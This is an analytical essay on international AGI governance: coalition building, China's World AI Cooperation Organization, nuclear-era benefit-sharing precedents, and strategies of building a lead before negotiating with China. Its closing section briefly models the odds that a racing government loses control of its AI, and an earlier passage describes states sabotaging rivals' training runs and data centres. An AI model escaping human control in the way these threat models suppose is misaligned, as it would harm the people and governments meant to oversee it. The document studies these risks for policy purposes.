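The best possible policy would cut emissions by 41 percent. China joins in every case, but a climate club can ask for much more if China is a founder, because outsiders then face the loss of a much larger market. When Europe and the United States start alone, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join early. China joins only after several rounds, when most of its other trading partners have joined.

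An allied AGI project might grow in the same way, with the chip suppliers joining first and China last. If so, its founders would need rules that China would accept from outside, which would probably be weaker than rules the United States and China could enforce together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that a club of like-minded countries makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later.

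Denying China chips would put less pressure on it than a worldwide climate club would. Outside such a club, China would lose access to nearly every market, while chip denial affects one industry, in which China is already trying to replace foreign suppliers. China could also retaliate against the members whose help the coalition most needs to keep chips from outsiders. It has restricted exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States before, and it could do the same to Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

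## Whether an allied project would produce a rival bloc

China could also respond to an allied project by forming its own coalition. It has already founded an international AI organisation with members in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America, even though no allied project exists yet.

### Why outsiders form groups

A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all of them can end up worse off even if nobody planned to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart would be very hard with AGI, because a model that can find and repair flaws in a country's own computers can also find flaws to exploit in another country's.

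The Soviet Union founded the Warsaw Pact in May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. The pact mainly formalized a bloc that already existed, although the timing suggests that one alliance produced the other. Moscow already had treaties with most of the pact's members and troops in several of them.

Countries without AI companies have more reason to fear losing access to AI than to fear an attack. A country that relied on an allied project could be cut off, as Anthropic's users were in June 2026. A second supplier would give it some protection.

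A new group also gives a large power a chance to lead. In 2014, Morse and Keohane introduced the term "competitive regime creation" for dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to China's new organisation.

Outsiders can ask to join the allied project, stay neutral or deal with both sides instead of forming a rival bloc. Such a bloc needs a leader with something to offer and followers who prefer that offer to the alternatives.

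### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, no country had formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement. The founders were China, 12 other Asian countries (including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia), ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

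The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI among its main functions.

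The fullest description of WAICO's planned work is 孙 and 周's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*. The first priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. WAICO will also match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, and support the United Nations' role in AI governance. The agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedures and membership. Joining does not affect a country's dealings with anyone else or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development.

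None of these accounts describes a power to inspect members, stop a training run or pool chips. WAICO therefore differs from both MAGIC, which would build advanced AI itself, and the MIRI halt, which would restrict it. Joint research could in principle grow into joint development, but the members have not agreed to build or fund a shared frontier model.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November there were 38 founding members, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Economic Daily* (经济日报). In early November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*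 (2026) reported. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

The members are too divided to form much of a bloc. Russia and Georgia have had no diplomatic relations since their 2008 war, and Vietnam and Brunei dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. These governments can agree to share training courses and technical standards, but they would find it much harder to trust one another with AGI.

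### How WAICO compares with other AI bodies

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance institutions and agreements. They chose prominent examples from four groups: Western bodies, universal ones such as the United Nations, regional strategies from the Global South, and Chinese-led initiatives. They recorded how each admits members and scored its breadth from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. From public documents, they also scored how much each emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into an index:

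orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a body puts more weight on sovereignty, development and openness, and a negative score means it puts more on rights and safety. The table gives some of the results.

| Body | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 |
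| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | A club of emerging economies | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| EU AI Act | One region | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation both focuses on development and admits every state without a test of political values. Only China's 2023 initiative has these features, and it is a declaration that WAICO would turn into an organisation. They see a second centre of AI governance forming around these features.

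The gap that WAICO fills is narrower than this suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, and it scores only half a point lower on orientation than China's 2023 initiative. Changing one principle's score by one step would erase that difference. The study did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. It also compared a proposal for WAICO with finished legal texts for several other bodies, and proposals tend to be broader.

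Four of the five researchers are based at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth is in Brazil, a founding member. They declare no competing interests and publish their data, so readers can check the scores. They also criticise WAICO's design, noting that nobody had settled who would fund it or make its decisions. But the choice of categories can favour an institution even when the scoring is fair, and the index places development and openness opposite rights and safety, which suits the way China presents WAICO.

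The founding membership mostly supports the study's three predictions. The study predicted that members would be mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and they are. It predicted no test of political values. The official accounts mention none, and a group that includes Brazil, Cuba and Iran would struggle to apply one. It also predicted little overlap with GPAI, which was founded in 2020, mostly by advanced economies, and asks members to share democratic values. At least two founders, Brazil and Serbia, also belong to GPAI, but none of the 29 founders is a major Western economy.

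These predictions are a weak test of whether a rival bloc is forming. Guey and colleagues already knew of reports about which regions China had invited countries from, and American allies were always unlikely to be among the first to join a Chinese-led body. China would probably attract the same members if it simply wanted to sell AI to developing countries. Guey and colleagues themselves consider WAICO more likely to coordinate the Global South than to write a competing set of rules.

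### Two groups on the Moon

Space is one field in which rival groups do build things. The American Artemis programme aims to return astronauts to the Moon. In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for space exploration. In March 2021 China and Russia agreed to build the International Lunar Research Station together.

The American group therefore came five months earlier. But a Chinese space official had talked about a lunar research base in January 2019, well before the Accords, and China's robotic Moon programme was much older. The Accords cannot have given China the idea, though they may have made it more eager to recruit partners. The Wolf Amendment had made it very difficult for China to work with NASA since 2011.

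Russia's decision to leave a joint Moon project with NASA is better evidence of how blocs form. In 2017 it agreed to help plan a station orbiting the Moon, but by 2020 the head of its space agency was complaining that the project was too centred on the United States. Nobody had excluded Russia, but it left because it expected to be a junior partner and China could offer it a more equal role. An allied AGI project in which the United States made all the decisions could lose partners in the same way, although Japan and South Korea depend on American protection and would find it harder to leave.

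By July 2025, 56 countries had signed the Accords, while about a dozen governments had joined China in the research station. Thailand and Senegal had joined both. Several of the station's members, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Venezuela, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, later helped found WAICO, as did Brazil, which had signed the Accords. A country can therefore side with the United States in one field and China in another.

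Countries can easily belong to both groups partly because membership requires little of them. Signatories of the Accords do not have to pay for a spacecraft. Most members of the Chinese-led station have no means of reaching the Moon, and China and Russia agreed to build most of it. A Chinese-led AGI project would probably divide the work just as unevenly, with China developing the models and the other members offering political support.

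### Did exclusion cause WAICO?

Exclusion may be part of the reason China founded WAICO. GPAI's democratic values kept China out, and American chip controls had limited its access to technology since 2022. But Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and China signed the joint declaration. It had published its own governance initiative about two weeks earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China was building its own framework while taking part in someone else's, so admitting it to a joint AGI project might not persuade it to stop.

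China's leaders give other reasons. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to calls from the Global South, and the *Economic Daily* complained that developing countries have too little say in AI governance. These explanations make China look good, but they describe a real gap. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies they examined made development a central goal.

WAICO could also help Chinese companies win customers. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with several regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. People who learn on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them, and common technical standards would make switching to an American supplier less attractive.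 China would have these reasons to found WAICO even if the United States never started an allied project.

An allied project could still make WAICO more like a bloc. If the project enforced the State Department's warning against belonging to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, countries like Brazil would have to choose, and some would choose China. If it instead let them use its models while staying in WAICO, they would have less reason to help China build an alternative.

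### What a rival development bloc would need

A Chinese-led development bloc would find chips the hardest thing to obtain. An allied project would recruit the main chip-supplying countries first, and no founder of WAICO can replace ASML's lithography machines or TSMC's factories. American sanctions limit the chips that Russia, Belarus and Iran can buy, so these countries are more likely to ask China for computing power than to supply it.

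Partners could help by hosting data centres with American chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to import. Indonesia and Brazil are founders, but the November 2026 rule restricts exports of advanced chips to both. Other members might host data centres until Washington restricted chip exports to them too. Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil could supply electricity, but China is not short of it.

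Money would be a smaller problem. The economies of Russia, Brazil and Indonesia are together about a third the size of China's. Xinhua put the value of China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025. Belfield estimates that a leading data centre could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, so China's government would probably have to pay for part of a national project, and its partners could do little more than share the cost.

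China also has far more AI engineers than its partners could send. Russia has strong mathematicians, and Vietnam, Iran and Brazil have good programmers, but a small number of them would add little to a workforce spread across more than 6,200 AI companies. The promised training places, about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, would transfer skills from China to other countries.

China would gain much more computing power by pooling its own AI chips than by adding foreign partners. Suppose its best-equipped developer controls a fifth of the country's AI chips. A national project with all of them would have five times as much computing power as that developer. If foreign partners then added a tenth to the Chinese total, the project would have 5.5 times as much. An allied project is therefore more likely to face a Chinese national effort than a bloc that develops AGI together.

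China's partners would matter more as customers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country cut off by an allied project could use those instead, which would weaken the penalty for staying outside. In the ten-state coalition model with *b* and *c* at 1, a penalty of 31.5 was just enough to keep every state inside. If Chinese models made up for half the loss, the penalty would fall to 15.75, and no more than seven states would stay. China could offer this alternative through ordinary sales and downloads, with or without WAICO. The alternative would be less valuable to other countries if the allied project's models became much better than China's.

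## Developing AGI in a small group and sharing the benefits: Atoms for Peace

An allied project could also try to win over other countries by sharing the benefits of AGI with those that agree not to build their own. The closest precedent is Atoms for Peace, an American policy of offering other countries civilian nuclear technology. It began with a speech in 1953, and in 1968 a treaty tied access to peaceful nuclear technology to a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

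### From a speech to a treaty

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected it. By December 1953 both countries had nuclear weapons. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn how to make the bomb.

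Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material. Governments with stockpiles would give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new UN agency, which would guard it and allocate it for use in medicine, agriculture and generating electricity in countries short of power. He hoped this would begin to reduce the destructive power of the stockpiles. The bank could start small, without the worldwide inspections that had caused suspicion. Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to be one of the contributors. He did not ask the countries that received material to give up nuclear weapons.

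The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the bank that Eisenhower described. Under its statute, which Belfield quotes, the agency was to promote atomic energy and ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for wider inspections came in the early 1970s.

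Governments conducted most nuclear trade directly with each other, and signed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. The United States still requires such an agreement before it exports reactors or their fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), and US law sets out when cooperation can end.

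The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added the promise missing from the speech, that countries without nuclear weapons would not acquire them. These countries also agreed to accept inspections. In return, Article 4 recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament. A review by the historians' forum H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) questions the usual account of this as a fair exchange, citing newer research showing that the two superpowers colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Their pressure may have mattered as much as the offer of reactors.

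### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes only, but India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2012) gives other examples in a post about his book *Atomic Assistance*. The head of South Africa's nuclear explosives programme in the 1970s had trained in the United States under Atoms for Peace, and the United States exported a research reactor to Iran in the 1960s. But Germany and Japan also received help, and they built large nuclear industries without actively pursuing weapons.

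Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) looks for a general pattern in the 2,000 agreements, using statistical tests and case studies of India and Pakistan. It finds that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists increased the risk. However, a government that already wanted a bomb would have had a reason to seek civilian agreements.

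In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputes part of this. He studied power reactors instead of agreements, and compared how often countries with and without reactors began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. Each observation is one country in one year. The numbers of programmes in the table are calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
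|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a reactor at least under construction started weapons programmes two and a half times as often as other countries, but they were also richer and more industrialised. After adjusting for that, Miller found that a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, which was not statistically significant. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24. Energy programmes also did not clearly help countries finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme acquired them, compared with three of the eight that pursued weapons without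 one.

With only 15 programmes in the data, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller concedes that their statistical power is limited, but notes that seven of his nine main estimates were negative, the opposite of what the usual view predicts.

Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different kinds of help. Miller left out research reactors, such as the one India used, and more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Electricity from a power station may add little to a country's ability to make a bomb, while training and research equipment add more. In an AGI project, letting a country use a finished model would differ in a similar way from teaching its engineers to train one.

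Miller also explains how a nuclear power programme can restrain a government from building weapons. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and sanctions can cut off fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Israel and North Korea instead secretly built reactors to make plutonium, without the cover of an energy programme.

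Nuclear aid can even weaken a weapons programme by giving scientists other options. Hymans (2011) studied Yugoslavia, which received generous aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Its scientists' foreign ties made them more willing to challenge the government or leave the country, which hastened the programme's collapse.

Today more than 30 countries have nuclear power plants and nine have nuclear weapons, according to the Energy for Growth Hub. The treaty allowed five of the nine to keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea joined but later left. The small total is encouraging, but it does not show that peaceful benefits persuaded the others, because some never wanted a bomb, some relied on an ally's, and some feared sanctions. H-Diplo/ISSF reviewers of Miller's later work point out that the effect of sanctions is hard to observe,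 because leaders who expect them may never start a programme.

### The technology that suppliers kept back

Suppliers were more willing to share reactors than the means of making nuclear fuel. Enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel can provide fuel for a power station or material for the core of a bomb. In the 1970s the United States worked to stop or restrict exports of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, with at least partial success in each case, as Miller recounts.

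The United States found it harder to get a general rule adopted. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling fuel-making technology to states that lacked it, but they could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The United States did get the United Arab Emirates to give up fuel-making in a 2009 agreement and later negotiated similar terms with Taiwan, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reported.

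Countries with advanced nuclear industries resisted. When the Carter administration tried to end the commercial use of plutonium, Western Europe and Japan argued that they needed it because uranium might run short (Miller 2001, a different Miller). These American allies had accepted limits on weapons, but they still would not depend on others for fuel if they could make their own.

Training a frontier model is the nearest AI equivalent to making nuclear fuel. Under a benefit-sharing agreement, countries would get the use of models in return for not training their own, which is the kind of concession that capable countries resisted most in the nuclear case. The agreement would also require more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries build a nuclear industry if they gave up the bomb. Giving up frontier training would mean giving up part of a country's AI industry.

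### What an AGI project could share

O'Keefe named his plan Chips for Peace after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The plan would require the countries that gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits, partly to compensate others for the cost of regulation. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for local engineers, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the offer from the start, because some governments in the Global South think the IAEA's benefits fell short of its promises.

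Chips for Peace requires less restraint than a joint project with a monopoly would. Members could still develop frontier AI if they met common safety standards. Similarly, the international AI agency that Belfield proposes would both promote and inspect frontier AI. Neither plan has yet required an estimate of how much a government would want in return for having no frontier developers at all.

The four main kinds of benefit differ in how much they would help a recipient that broke its promise.

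| Benefit | How it could help a country build AGI | What the project could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Help with research, and outputs for training other models | All further use, immediately |
| Revenue | Money for chips and engineers | Future payments |
| Medicines and other products | Very little | Future deliveries |
| Chips | Computing power for training | Future deliveries, and old chips only if remote controls work |

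Medicines are the safest benefit to share, but they would not replace an AI industry. Enough shared revenue could. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and gave 10 percent to the seven billion people outside its member countries, each would get about $14 a year. MacAskill's plan would reserve some equity for non-members, and its value to them would depend just as heavily on the size of their share.

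Existing offers are far smaller. Belfield describes a French government commission's ideas for a €500 million public-interest AI fund and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Sharing benefits might also reduce the demand for national AI programmes without a treaty. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government give other countries access to useful AI applications, so that fewer of them want their own computing power for frontier AI. This would be easier to start than a formal exchange, because no country would have to give anything up. But that also means a country could accept the applications and begin a frontier programme anyway.

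Chips would be the most attractive benefit for a country that wanted its own industry, but the most dangerous for the project to share. The US tried to ration chips by country with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A benefits treaty would instead need conditions that any country could meet, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

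### Control and dependence

A project that gives other countries only access to its models keeps more control than Canada had over the reactor it supplied to India. Canada could refuse further help after India's 1974 nuclear test, but India still had the reactor and the plutonium. An AI provider can see what users ask for, block dangerous requests and close an account within seconds. A country that lost access would keep only the outputs it had saved.

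However, access to the project's models would reveal less about a country's secret work than a nuclear power programme does, because reactors are large, need foreign parts and are inspected. A government could use the project's models openly while training its own in a hidden data centre, and the project's records would not show it. The project could require data centre inspections in exchange for access, but access would be easy to withdraw and compliance hard to check. Supplying chips to inspected sites would let the project see more of what the recipient was doing, but would also leave the recipient with more to keep if the arrangement ended.

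Recipients would also be more dependent on their supplier than countries with reactors are. A power station can run for months on the fuel already inside it, which gives its owner time to find another supplier, whereas a hospital system or an army built around a foreign model could stop working the day the supplier cut off access. The threat of a cutoff would enforce the agreement, just as the threat to fuel supplies discouraged nuclear weapons programmes in Miller's account, but it also gives governments a good reason not to sign.

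One possible compromise is based on Eisenhower's proposed bank of nuclear material. An international agency could hold chips and a copy of a model, and keep running it for countries that followed the rules even if the United States objected. The model could be less capable than the project's best, so that its theft would do less harm. Recipients could rely on this reserve during a dispute, but the agency would need a host that could not simply seize the chips and model.

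Every additional supplier also weakens the project's control. Most other nuclear suppliers set looser conditions than the United States (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2012), so a country that disliked the American terms could sometimes buy elsewhere. Miller warns in a Belfer Center policy brief that the decline of the American nuclear industry has reduced Washington's ability to enforce its rules through trade. Countries can already download capable Chinese AI models without promising anything, and O'Keefe expects China's offers to compete with Chips for Peace.

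### A rival that can build its own

A country far behind in AI would give up little by accepting the bargain. China would give up a programme that might win. Suppose a country's own programme has a probability *p* of reaching AGI first, winning is worth *V*, and the programme costs *C*. The project offers benefits worth *B*, and the country believes it will receive them with probability *q*. It should accept if

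*qB* ≥ *pV* − *C*.

Let *V* be 100 and *C* be 5. A country with a 1 percent chance of winning would lose 4 by trying, so it would accept any offer, but it would not have built AGI anyway. If China had a 30 percent chance, its programme would be worth 25. If it also thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the United States would keep its promise, it would want promised benefits worth 50, half the value of winning. China would want even more if a programme that came second was worth something, as its AI industry clearly is.

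China would settle for smaller benefits if it feared an accident. If it thought that half of all victories would end in disaster, and counted a disaster as worth nothing, its programme would be worth 10 and it would accept benefits worth 20. Greater trust would also reduce the benefits it required, but the history of nuclear trade gives China little reason for trust. The two countries reached a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985 that did not take effect until 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015). A 13-year delay in receiving AI benefits could cover the whole period in which having AGI mattered most.

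The nuclear bargain did not require a near-equal rival to give up its programme. Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to contribute to the bank of fissile material, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the Soviet Union and China keep their weapons. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) points out that the superpowers competed to sell reactors to developing countries while signing arms-control agreements. The main sellers eventually accepted common export conditions. The five countries that build most of the world's power reactors, including China and Russia, all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which calls for inspections of what its members export.

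The precedent therefore fits an agreement in which the United States and China both supply AI to other countries on common terms. Both could refuse to sell large numbers of chips to countries that don't accept inspections, and stop publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. That would make it harder for a third country to use one supplier's offer to get looser terms from the other. But both would still have their own frontier programmes, and the agreement would do nothing by itself to stop them racing.

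## Building a lead first and negotiating later

China would demand much larger concessions to give up an AGI programme that might win than one that had no chance. Some American writers therefore want the allies to pull far ahead first and offer China terms afterwards. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his proposed partnership, and others have centred their plans on this order.

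### Three versions of the strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, growing quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. He expects the coalition's adversaries to become so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the essay's central passage on the plan.

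The article points out that Amodei would also use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help democratise them. That makes the bargain much less attractive to the Chinese Communist Party, which could lose power by accepting it.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He wants the democratic allies to lead by about two years. They could use part of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months while AI was rapidly improving itself. He thinks a two-month lead would leave them no margin for safety. He would also promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

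Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He thinks an earlier treaty would fail because, if a few months' lead could decide everything, a state that secretly broke the treaty would gain too much.

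The third version comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic, whose policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed China's access to chips in foreign data centres and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. In the other, the United States has left these gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic supports talking to China about safety in either case but expects the talks to go best if the American lead is large, though the paper offers little argument for this.

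Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States makes its offer when victory is clear. But without a finish line, that moment may never come, and a government that is ahead can always find reasons to wait for a stronger position.

These plans depend on a lead that the allies do not have yet. If Chinese companies are three to nine months behind, the allies would have to extend their lead by at least three months to reach the bottom of Anthropic's range and by 15 to 21 months to reach Aschenbrenner's two years.

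Anthropic has a commercial interest in this strategy. The measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors and help American companies sell AI abroad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. After writing his essays, he founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to course material from Aalborg University. These financial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they give China reason to doubt that an offer based on those arguments would be about safety. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's policy positions already looks for commercial motives behind them.

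### What Amodei's 2026 essays say about China

In June 2026, Amodei still wanted a democratic coalition that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he also wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order, so talks with China would not have to wait for a decisive lead.

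Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei also writes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of three to nine months is too short for that, so he needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He praises the new channel for reporting AI incidents but rejects a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states "must not" build AI first.

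Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against this plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any plausible American lead could provide. He would instead have the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

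### Why a rival might not wait

Any plan to negotiate later assumes that China will let the allies get far enough ahead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a state might not let a rival do this. Two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because fighting harms both. But if one of them is growing stronger, the other may have no reason to believe its promises about how it will behave later. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

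Suppose the allies and a rival are competing for a prize worth 1. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival would win a conflict today with probability 0.4, but once the allies have built their lead, that probability will fall to 0.1.

| | Today | After the allies build their lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| What fighting is worth to the rival | 0.3 | 0 |
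| What fighting is worth to the allies | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Most the allies would concede to avoid fighting | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The rival can get 0.3 by acting now. If it waits, the allies will concede at most 0.2, because they could get 0.8 by fighting. The allies would promise 0.3 today to keep the peace, since fighting today would leave them with 0.5. But the rival knows the allies will have no reason to keep this promise once they are stronger, so it will wait only if something binds them to it.

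The rival might get less than 0.2. By then, fighting would be worth nothing to it, so allies that bargained hard could offer it almost nothing and still expect it to accept.

In this model, the problem arises when the rival's chance of winning falls by more than the combined damage from fighting, and here the fall is 0.3 and the combined damage is 0.2. If fighting did 0.15 of damage to each side, the rival would get 0.25 by acting now and could get as much by waiting. A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than that, which makes an open attack on the allies unlikely.

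Each side would lose less from sabotage. If the loss were only 0.05 each and the odds stayed the same, acting now would be worth 0.35 to the rival, and the allies would later concede no more than 0.15. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a state might stop a rival's bid for dominance. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such attacks to deter any state from trying to dominate the others, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction".

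If they are right, the allies could provoke an attack before they had the lead they wanted to negotiate from. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives for first strikes, and he intends his offer partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer only after victory is clear, and the rival has the strongest reason to act before then. Bauschard makes the same objection, that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

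A rival may also fail to act in time. It would have to know which data centres mattered, which would be harder if developers spread their work over many sites. An attack might only delay the allies and invite retaliation. If the rival's chance of success today were 0.2 instead of 0.4, acting would be worth 0.1, and it could do better by waiting for an offer. Building a lead first is therefore safest against a rival that is already weak, but China is the strongest competitor the United States has.

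### Would anyone win the race?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before anyone gets it. Developers who rush are more likely to lose control of it, and a government or company that did control it could become too powerful for its own democracy.

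Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. Which dilemma they face depends largely on how dangerous racing is. Suppose shared restraint is worth 50 to each government and winning is worth 100, but a government that races loses control of its AI with probability *r* and then gets nothing. A government that secretly races while the other holds back gets 100(1 − *r*) on average, if it always finishes first. When *r* is above one-half, both governments prefer shared restraint and mainly need to verify that the other is holding back. When *r* is below one-half, each is tempted to cheat, so verification has to come with penalties.

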